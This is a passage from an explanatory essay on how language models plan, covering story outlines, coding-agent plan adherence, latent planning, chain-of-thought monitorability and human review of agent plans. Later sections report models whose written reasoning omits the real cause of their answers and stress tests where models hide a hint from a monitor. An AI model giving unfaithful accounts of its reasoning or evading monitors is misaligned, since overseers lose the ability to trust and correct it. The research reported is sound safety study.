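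Forgotten requirements don't seem to explain all of the damage. In 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements, the staged versions still scored 0.24 points lower for structure, probably because the model had already built a story before it was told where the story was going. If an editor reveals at the sixth message that the gardener is the thief, the model has to fit him into a plot that may already point to the sister. Three human raters read 50 of the pairs and also rated the staged stories about half a point lower for coherence.

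Larger models might cope better, and the experiment wasn't quite like real editing, because the researchers fixed the messages in advance, whereas an editor often adds a requirement because of something she has just read. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to settle the important facts before the model starts writing, which a person can do in a prompt as well as in an outline.

The third option, revision, lets the editor respond to an actual story. But without an outline or record of what depends on the thief, she has to compare two 10,000-word drafts to find any side effects. Song's self-revision system came last on one scale and second to last on the other, so just telling a model to improve its work may not help. However, that system had no instructions about what to look for, so its results are weak evidence about how a model would handle a specific request from an editor.

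Single calls are so cheap that an editor can also ask for several stories and choose one. At Wan and Chen's prices, seven or eight would cost as much as one from NSTAgent. But the saving is only about 15 cents a story, and for most editors that matters far less than the time spent reading. Seven stories of 10,000 words take more than four hours to read, while a careful look at a ten-chapter outline would take a few minutes.

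### Errors inherited from an outline

A model writing without a required outline can't copy mistakes from one, such as the footballer's invented first name in Narayan and colleagues' experiments. Bai and colleagues also had to discard some training examples in which the text broke down because the plan had too many steps. They discarded only about 0.2% of their examples for this and other reasons, such as being too short.

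An early mistake can still affect later text when a model writes without an outline. Once the model has written that the sister was upstairs at eight o'clock, the rest of the story has to fit that sentence, even if it was a mistake. The one-call stories had more contradictions than NSTAgent's, so any errors they avoided by having no outline didn't make them more consistent overall. An error in an outline can affect more of the book, because every chapter depends on the outline, but an editor has a reasonable chance of spotting it in such a short document.

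### Surprise and variety

Outlines may make stories predictable. A model that has committed to twelve chapter summaries has less freedom to follow an unexpected idea, and a system that always uses five acts will tend to give its stories the same structure. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of models fine-tuned on planned texts. They call the training examples "structurally monotonous" but don't measure this.

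The available measurements are weak and inconsistent. Among Song's systems, those with outlines more faithful to the source text tended to score slightly lower for surprise (a correlation of −0.28) and creativity (−0.21). Faithfulness here measures how closely the outline matched an existing text, not how closely the new text followed the outline. But SuperWriter, which had the most faithful outlines, scored highest for creativity and second for surprise. The plain single call scored 7.1 for creativity, against SuperWriter's 7.3, and half a point lower than SuperWriter for surprise.

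Singh and colleagues' experiment bears on the question indirectly, because a model that receives its instructions in stages can't plan the whole story at the start. The judge model rated the staged stories slightly more original, by 0.08 points out of 5. The gap grew to 0.36 among pairs that met the same share of requirements. Human raters scored the staged stories 0.19 points lower, although that difference could easily be due to chance. If late instructions make stories more original, the effect was too small or too subtle for these readers to notice.

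The evidence that planned texts are repetitive is somewhat better. When GPT-4o wrote from a paragraph-by-paragraph plan, Bai and colleagues noticed that it sometimes restated earlier points or kept adding summaries. Its scores for breadth and depth rose by about 5%, while those for coherence and clarity fell by about 2%. The gain in breadth and depth fits the earlier finding that DOC's detailed outlines seemed to make stories more interesting by giving them more events.

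All of these results concern individual texts, so they don't show whether outlines make stories more alike. Testing that would mean generating many stories from the same request, with and without an outline, and comparing their plots. The answer might depend on who writes the outline. A model asked for a country-house mystery may well choose the sister as the thief every time, with or without a plan. An editor who changes the thief to the gardener in the outline gets a less obvious culprit and can place the clues early enough for readers to accept him.

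## Does a stated plan govern a long run of work?

Coding agents give clearer evidence than stories do about whether a model follows its plan. An agent chooses each action, such as opening a file or running a test, after seeing the result of the last one. The program around it logs every action, so researchers can change the plan, run the agent again and compare the logs. As with an outline, usually nothing forces the agent to follow its plan.

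### Measuring adherence to a repair plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real software. They used four models and eight plan settings. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
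3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run that test, and write others, to check the fix.

They scored each run on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

phases covered = planned phases that occur ÷ all planned phases

order kept = largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the right order ÷ all planned phases

freedom from unplanned phases = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occur)

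Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, runs the project's existing tests, then writes a new test to check the fix. It has covered three of the four planned phases, for a score of 0.75. Those three are in the right order, which also gives 0.75. Running the existing tests isn't in the plan, so the last score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The overall score is the cube root of the product of all three, about 0.77.

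Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores, so omissions reduce the overall score more than changes of order do. In one of the paper's examples, an agent spent four steps trying to reproduce a bug before it looked at the code. It eventually covered every phase, with three of the four in order, so its overall score works out to 0.91, even though its fix failed.

| Model | Adherence when it fixed the bug | Adherence when it didn't | Bugs fixed |
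|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% |

These results are for the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Devstral-small followed the plan almost exactly, apart from also running existing tests. The other models often skipped reproducing the bug. Within each model, adherence was about the same whether or not the fix worked, so an auditor couldn't use it to pick out the bad fixes. The hardest bugs were a partial exception, with GPT-5 mini's adherence at 0.83 on the bugs it fixed and 0.68 on the rest, and DeepSeek-V3's at 0.88 and 0.64. However, these models presumably fixed few of the hardest bugs.

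### What happened when the plan changed

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they went through most of the same phases anyway. The DeepSeek models often just read the code and patched it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially. The plan evidently affected even models that followed it loosely.

A plan with a missing phase could do more harm than no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed only the bug reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, and fixed notably fewer. The incomplete plan seems to have discouraged a useful step that the models would otherwise take on their own.

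The results from DeepSeek-R1 are weaker evidence for this. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, which caused repeated errors and ended the runs early. But the same thing happened in 413 runs when the researchers only added a request for a summary of the changes at the end, which is unlikely to make a bug harder to fix. The model was probably reacting more to small changes in its prompt than to the quality of the plan.

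Sensible additions to the plan could hurt other models too. One version had the agent run the project's existing tests first and again at the end. Success rates fell very little for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already ran such tests, and further for DeepSeek-V3, which didn't. Early test runs probably hurt because they fill the prompt with long output, much of it irrelevant to the bug, that stays there during every later decision. The agent can end up repairing the test environment instead of the software. The closing summary did almost no harm to the three models other than DeepSeek-R1, because no repair work came after it.

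A step can also be sensible in general but too difficult for the model. In some cases the standard plan led an agent to write a faulty test for the bug, after which it kept changing its patch in a vain attempt to satisfy the test. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. (It may have remembered the fix from its training data, since these bug reports are public.)

Models also departed from instructions that conflicted with their usual behavior. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 usually complied and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but that gain is too small to be meaningful because results vary between runs. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, even GPT-5 mini, the most consistent model, got the same result every time on only 401 of the 500 bugs. On the bugs where DeepSeek-V3's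 results were stable, the new order lowered its success rate from 38.3% to 38%.

Liu and colleagues report that repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for every model. They think the repetition stopped agents from drifting into side tasks. But better adherence can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3's adherence score rose by only 0.02, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.72 to 0.42 in the runs where it failed to fix the bug.

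On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, adherence to the plan was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models kept reading and patching code without reaching validation. The size of the drop is uncertain because this comparison used only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one of the models could fix them.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

SWE-agent's designers supplied its plan, which suits almost any bug. An outline is usually more specific, and the model often writes it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether all the steps it could score had happened, and in the stated order, allowing other actions in between.

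Between 12% and 45% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model, in software repair, household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, and one set of web tasks. On a second set of web tasks, the range was 42–68%. The paper's summary gives the first range as 22–45%, but its results include one model that kept to the plan in 12% of software repair runs.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to keep to longer plans. On the first set of web tasks, it kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. This drop could occur even if the plan's influence stayed constant throughout the run. An agent with the same 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans. Similarly, a model writing from a long outline will almost always miss some part of it, even if it follows the last chapter as well as the first.

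Oota and colleagues also built plans into the program, so that the model received one part at a time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% using a method that writes several plans, tries them all and picks the best attempt. Success on software repair rose from 36% to 44% using a method that splits the task into subgoals and delegates them. Making the model follow a plan accounts for only a small part of these gains, since success reached just 56% on the household tasks and 37% on software repair when the program wrote one plan in advance and went through it without revision.

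Rating the plan beforehand didn't do much to predict success either. On the household tasks, a model rated DeepSeek's plans in the ordinary loop at 2.84 out of 3, yet the agent succeeded less than half the time. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was never above 0.18 for any method. A reviewer who judges plans as this model did would therefore learn little about how the work will turn out.

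### Swapping in another problem's plan

Adherence alone doesn't show that a plan caused anything. A more direct test is to replace the plan and see what changes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, did this with mathematics problems. They trained four small models to write a "preplan" before writing a plan and a solution. The preplan describes the type of problem, which methods might apply and what could go wrong. In the test, they replaced the preplan and let the model write the rest. Each model attempted each problem 16 times, and its most common answer counted.

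| Note the model received | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 97.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 65.8% |
| Its own, with the sentences shuffled | 96.4% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| A generic note with no real content | 94.2% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| A note about another problem | 46.8% | 27.8% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The last row shows that the models used the note. If they had ignored it, a note about another problem would have done no harm. Replacing the note was not enough by itself to cause the collapse, because the generic note did not cause one.

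But the note didn't fully control the solution. Even when the note pointed to the wrong kind of problem, Qwen3-4B's most common answer was right for nearly half the questions, and at least one of its 16 attempts was right for 79.2% of all questions. The model could still see the original question, which was sometimes enough to overcome the misleading note. It also did nearly as well with an empty note as with its own, so a bad note could lower its accuracy far more than a good one raised it.

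The experiment counted only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the models followed the wrong note or were merely confused by it. To show steering, Wang and Zhang would have needed to swap in a note recommending a different valid method and check whether the solution used it. For the necklace mystery, their test is like giving the model the outline of a different book. The story would get worse, but the editor still wouldn't know whether changing the thief to the gardener in the outline produces a story in which the gardener did it.

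The models' training also encouraged this dependence by rewarding plans that followed the note, so a model without such training might be harder to mislead. The paper's conclusion that the content of the note matters, rather than the order of its sentences, doesn't hold for Llama, which did slightly worse with its own note shuffled than with an empty one.

### Do plans fade?

A plan's effect could be strong at the start of a run and weaken as observations and error messages pile up after it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this decline in a model's internal activations. They had an agent write a plan early in a household task and then continue. Next, they replayed the same actions and observations to the model without the plan or the request for it, and compared the activations in the two versions just before each action. On their scale, 0 means the activations point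 in the same direction.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference over 80 tasks fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop.

The title suggests that the plan stopped mattering, but the design allows other explanations, as Mehta and Datta acknowledge:

- After the first action, both versions contain what the agent wrote when it chose that action. If it wrote that it would heat the mug next, part of the plan is now in the version that was supposed to have none. The difference would then shrink even if the plan still mattered.
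- The version with the plan is longer, and its later text sits at different positions. An exchange of the same length about the weather might also cause a large difference that soon shrinks, but the researchers didn't test one.
- A small difference in activations can still change an action, and a large one can leave it the same.

The pattern isn't universal either. In a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the difference grew over the run instead of shrinking.

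A separate experiment tested what to keep in a prompt. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of household runs with its full history and 22.0% when the program kept only its basic instructions and the four most recent messages. When the program also kept the plan, the model completed 20.7%. The plan couldn't make up for losing what the agent had seen and done. An outline probably can't replace earlier chapters for much the same reason.

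Repeating the plan helped in software repair but not in household tasks, where agents with and without repeated plans differed by at most one solved task out of 30. This may be because SWE-agent's four phases remain good advice throughout a repair, whereas a plan to fetch a mug from a particular cupboard is useless once the cupboard is found empty. Outlines are also specific, so repeating one to a model that has departed from it might cause contradictions.

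### Labelling steps in prose

Liu and colleagues could sort actions into phases automatically because opening a file looks nothing like running a test. Less standard steps are harder to classify, even when the log is complete. Oota and colleagues had two people judge whether 100 household runs had followed their plans. The judges' agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checking program agreed with each judge about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

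Prose should be even harder to check against a plan. Suppose an outline says that the sister decides in chapter 2 to steal the necklace, but in the text she only looks at it for a long time and asks when the owner will be out. One reader might say that she has decided, and another that she is only tempted. The measure of unplanned phases wouldn't work at all, because good fiction is full of details that no outline mentions, such as a maid pouring tea, and a story shouldn't lose points for them.

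A finished software repair can also be tested independently of the plan, so researchers can tell whether a departure from the plan helped or hurt. Stories have no such test. If the model leaves out a planned scene, an editor has to judge whether the omission was a mistake or an improvement.

In fiction, as in coding, a plan probably competes with a model's habits. A model that usually ends mysteries with a confession may write one even if the outline doesn't include it, much as Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them regardless of the plan's order. An outline that leaves out the clues might lead the model to plant fewer than it would have without an outline. These studies didn't test that on stories, but an editor could easily do so by generating several versions of the mystery with and without the entry for the blue thread.

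## How much planning stays out of sight?

Even when a model follows its outline closely, the outline may leave out the real reasons for its choices. Suppose the model makes the owner's sister the thief and adds a note that she has the strongest motive. The real cause might be that the editor's request mentioned the sister first. The editor could test this by listing the characters in a different order and seeing whether the thief changes. She can check whether the book explains the blue thread without knowing the real cause, but she would need to know it to understand a pattern across books, such as the thief always being someone's sister.

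Some planning may also happen inside the model without becoming text. Researchers can now look for this directly, though so far they have mostly looked for planning a few words ahead.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word or concept later (forward planning). The same representation must also shape the words before it so that the planned word or concept fits (backward planning).

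Writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably involves only forward planning. A model may already represent Austin internally when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

Predicting a later word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future output is easy to predict, but the task requires no planning.

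The main test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and to write "an" instead of "a", the model needs some information about a noun it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them did well when the right article was "a", which is much more common in English. When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, the middle two did better, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

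The smaller models may have failed even when they could work out what came next. In a similar task about counting dogs, they calculated the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To find the mechanism, the researchers broke the activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. In the largest model, features for accounting were active before the article and strengthened other features that favoured "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly chosen it. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely where models had got it wrong, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Neither change made much difference to "a", presumably because a model writes "a" by default.

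A simpler explanation is that the accounting features raise the probability of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. The researchers tested this by changing the accounting features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article.

### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. It generally showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, it used the sound at the end of the first line to find a rhyming word.

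The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme roughly 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written with and without this change, and had the model finish both with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often, so the earlier words in the changed lines had not prepared for the new ending. (The test could miss slight preparation, since many lines can end in several different words.)

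In a small minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a clearer result in an earlier experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, where they also try a version of its couplet on another model. The couplet's first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a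 powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself, as backward planning requires.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no feature that represented the rhyme early and also influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" began to affect the model's output only when it reached that word, so it seems to have improvised. However, the search covered only enough features to reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction at each step, so it could have missed a plan in the rest.

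The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value in each pair, which the code expresses with the number 1. A feature for that number was active eight tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule. On other tasks in the set, and even on neighbouring words within one task, the model improvised. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that models learn to plan piecemeal, where it helps them most, and don't have one general planning mechanism.

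### From a line to a plot

These experiments cover distances from one word to one line of verse or code. In a 10,000-word mystery, the blue thread in chapter 3 and the sister's exposure in chapter 11 are more than 6,000 words apart. None of the results shows whether a model writing chapter 3 already represents the sister as guilty. Planning increased with size in the Qwen models, and the leading models of late 2026 are probably far larger than any of them. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, because a model trained that way has to continue from text it wrote itself.

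Plots are also harder to test. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the future word is already in the prompt, since the model may only be paying attention to the earlier mention. By chapter 11, the text has mentioned the sister dozens of times, and no single word stands for her guilt. Researchers could in principle trace the causes of something broader, such as the decision to make a character look suspicious, but Hanna and Ameisen note that few have tried.

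They also discuss a study by Dong and colleagues that did involve stories. Dong and colleagues found that the activations produced by a story request contained information about the story to come, and they treated this as planning. But if the request mentions a jealous sister, anyone could guess that she will cause trouble. The model might make the same guess again in every chapter without ever settling on a plan.

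Writing each chapter in a separate call limits how much a hidden plan can affect later chapters, because each call receives the outline as text but not the activations that produced it. But the model may still have the same tendencies in every call. In a mystery, for example, a model that tends to make the sister the culprit could cast suspicion on her even when the outline says the gardener did it.

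### When is written reasoning useful?

Over the length of a story, a plan is more likely to appear in the model's written reasoning, as it may have done when models in reasoning mode wrote whole mysteries in one call. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "The sister should do it, because she needs the money." An editor can ask three separate questions about it:

- Can she read and understand it?
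- Did the need for money really lead the model to choose the sister?
- Does the sentence help her predict what the story will do, or notice when something is wrong with it?

The answers can differ. If the model chose the sister because the request mentioned her first, the sentence is readable but unfaithful. It could still be useful, because the editor can learn from it who the thief will be and that the story should mention her debts.

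Li and colleagues found the opposite combination in their study of security flaws. A jury of language models judged the reasoning to be poor, but it seemed to have some connection to the model's computation. When the researchers removed a pattern in the activations associated with pointing out a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns.

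Across three models, the automated jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One of these analyses wrongly claimed that a program would copy more text than it had made room for, because a special character would make it underestimate the text's length. The program actually stops both measuring and copying at that character. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, but both human reviewers rejected it. Overall, the two reviewers agreed with each other moderately well (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the jury's agreement with either reviewer was about 0.15. The reasoning therefore gave people enough information to judge it fairly consistently, but the jury could not.

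In the study's experiment with misleading hints, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and 73% of the selected reasoning samples mentioned the expert. A model can mention the expert without accurately describing how the endorsement affected its answer, so a reader could easily mistake the mention for a faithful explanation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has evidence from a much stronger model. A second model, acting as a monitor, tried to answer questions about what Astra had done, using Astra's written reasoning, its actions and final answers, or all of these. Monitors generally did much better when they could read the reasoning. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of this difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer samples of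 equal length.

It did not disappear in health questions where the testers added something to the prompt, apparently a patient's opinion. The addition changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the addition. The reasoning was readable but left out a real cause. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did, so Astra was easier to judge for a monitor that saw only the answers. An editor who wants to know why the sister did it might similarly learn more from asking the model directly than from reading its notes, although neither account is certain to be true.

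Training that shapes a model's visible reasoning, for example to make it shorter, can also make it less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can restore part of what was lost.

### Summaries of the reasoning

Some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an editor may not see the original. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Suppose the original reads, "The gardener would be less obvious. But then who left the silk? Go with the sister, fix the thread later." The summary might read, "Chose the sister as the thief because the evidence supports her." The editor wouldn't know that the model had considered the gardener or that it hadn't yet explained the silk. The risk is plausible, but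 Li and colleagues didn't measure it, because they worked only with open models whose full reasoning they could read.

Developers have reasons to withhold a model's original reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. They therefore recommend giving the full, unsummarised reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluation organisation METR under agreed terms.

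Access alone would not guarantee useful reasoning. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring:

1. The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation behind the answer.
4. A monitor can use it to catch harmful behaviour.
5. It adds something to what the monitor could learn from the model's actions alone.

One paper proposes five indicators and compares them with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each had appeared in at least one company's reports. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

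Readers may need help understanding even the full reasoning. In a recent report on its agents' behaviour, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the excerpts were hard to follow. Davies and Bearman suggest scoring the readability of reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). This score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true.

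Some researchers recommend using several tests of faithfulness because each detects a different problem. A tester can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse. In an experiment similar to the second test, researchers replaced one problem's plan with another's.

### Models that do more before writing

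Models write out their reasoning partly because they can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. Researchers call this limit a model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). On harder problems, the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back in. A model that can do more computation per token may need to write down less.

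OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When prevented from writing any reasoning, Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models under the same restriction, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. The overview cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a version of Astra without reasoning.

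Press reports attributed part of the change to a design called a looped model or recurrent depth. An ordinary model passes its activations through a stack of layers once for each token, while a looped model passes them through some or all of the same layers several times:

effective depth = layers in the stack × number of passes

When a model repeats its whole stack of layers, its effective depth is the number of layers times the number of passes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, has 48 layers and normally makes four passes, for an effective depth of 192. The extra passes add depth without adding parameters, and they produce no text.

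Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more passes make reasoning less informative. They gave models problems with the correct answer included as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on that guess. The score allows for problems the model might have solved anyway:

score = share of correct answers where the monitor sees reliance on the guess ÷ smallest share of correct answers that the guess must account for

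For example, if a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, the guess must account for at least half of the correct answers. If the monitor detects reliance on the guess in 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Any score above 1 counts as 1.

The clearest drops came in stress tests that told the model not to reveal the guess. These are the scores for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking:

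| Type of problem | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On five other kinds of task, scores for the reasoning stayed fairly stable. Eight passes is also twice the model's usual number, so the drops may not reflect normal use. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less controlled, because the models also differed in training.

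It is therefore uncertain how much the design explains about Astra. OpenAI had not categorically confirmed that Astra was a looped model when Davies and Bearman last updated their report in October. Fortune (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The technical writer Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers doesn't hide written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making an ordinary model larger would do the same.

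Writing systems could still use outlines even if models did more of their reasoning internally. A model that can plan a mystery without notes can still write twelve chapter summaries on request, and a program can still block work on chapter 1 until an editor approves them. But the outline might be all the editor gets. If she wondered why the sister was the thief, there might be no earlier notes to check, and she would have to rely on whatever explanation the model gave when she asked.

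## Do people find more mistakes when they can review a plan?

An editor who notices a mistake in an outline can fix it easily before the writing starts. But people who review plans for AI agents often miss mistakes. They tend to approve plans that look sensible, and their changes sometimes make a good plan worse. These findings come mostly from short practical tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an outline helps people find faults in a novel or report.

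### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. About a quarter of the people could only watch, about a quarter could edit the plan, about a quarter could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and the rest could do both.

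Three of the six original plans were flawed. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, including those that people had edited, and asked each person whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct result. They used the answers to measure calibrated trust, which means trusting good plans and distrusting bad ones:

calibrated trust = (people who trusted a plan rated 5 + people who distrusted a plan rated below 5) ÷ all people

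On the three tasks with flawed plans, calibrated trust was between 3% and 27%, depending on the task and the group. On the three with sound plans, it was between 75% and 97%, because people trusted nearly all the plans, whether they were sound or flawed. The published averages imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both kinds. Someone who trusted all six plans would have scored 50% overall, and all four groups averaged 50% or 51%.

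The table shows how often people who couldn't edit a plan trusted it, and how often the agent got the right result. Each range covers two groups, only one of which could correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results, fixed plan | Correct results, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Both trades are in one step | 80–89% | 0% | 10–13% |
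| Pay a credit card debt | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a television repair | An unnecessary last step | 90–97% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 94–97% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book two flights | None | 84–87% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

The currency task shows the benefit of editing. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the trades under the original plan. Splitting the step fixed this, but most people who could edit the plan still got a wrong result.

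Editing did the most harm in the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average plan quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. People deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, so they may have been more willing to tidy a plan than to work out how the agent would interpret it. Overall, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they got correct results.

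Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made people less confident in the plan. One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The flaws were hard to see. A tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, but a plan that breaks it still looks reasonable to anyone who forgets the rule. The measure of trust is also imperfect, because it depends on the plan's rating and not on the result. Working alone, the agent paid the credit card debt correctly 78% of the time, yet anyone who trusted that plan counted as wrong. The plan for the Japan trip was perfect, so people who trusted it counted as right, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Working alone from that plan, it succeeded only 6% of the time.

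The Japan task also shows that reviewing a plan can't catch every mistake. The mistake didn't exist until the agent chose the itinerary, so only people who could correct its actions had a chance to fix it. They got correct results 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the others. Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo. A current model would presumably make far fewer such mistakes, but it could still make some when carrying out a good plan.

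### What people do when a tool asks for approval

Many coding tools now have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one version. A separate planning agent writes the plan to a file, and the main agent shows it to the user, who approves it or asks for changes. If a failed test later reveals a deeper problem, the main agent can request a new plan. Some research tools work similarly. For example, Google's Deep Research can revise its plan in response to the user's comments.

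Some developers find reviewing a plan useful. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who reviews the plan before the agent "does a ton of work", and another who finds code much easier to review if it started from their own specification. The second view is plausible because a developer who wrote the specification knows what the code should do, but easier reviewing doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed mistakes. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question. It suggests comparing how quickly projects accept code changes made with and without a plan, and how often they later reverse them.

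*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared working on spreadsheets with and without an AI agent's plan mode. Twenty-four people each completed two tasks, such as making a household budget, one with plan mode and one without. In plan mode, the agent asked questions, wrote a plan of up to seven steps and waited for approval. People then spent fewer rounds revising the spreadsheet (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2 without plan mode), but they took longer overall, and the finished spreadsheets were much the same.

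Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although most liked being able to. People stated an average of 4.1 requirements in answer to the agent's questions, but only 0.7 after seeing the plan. An editor might therefore find a question such as "Who should readers suspect first?" more useful than a request to approve twelve chapter summaries.

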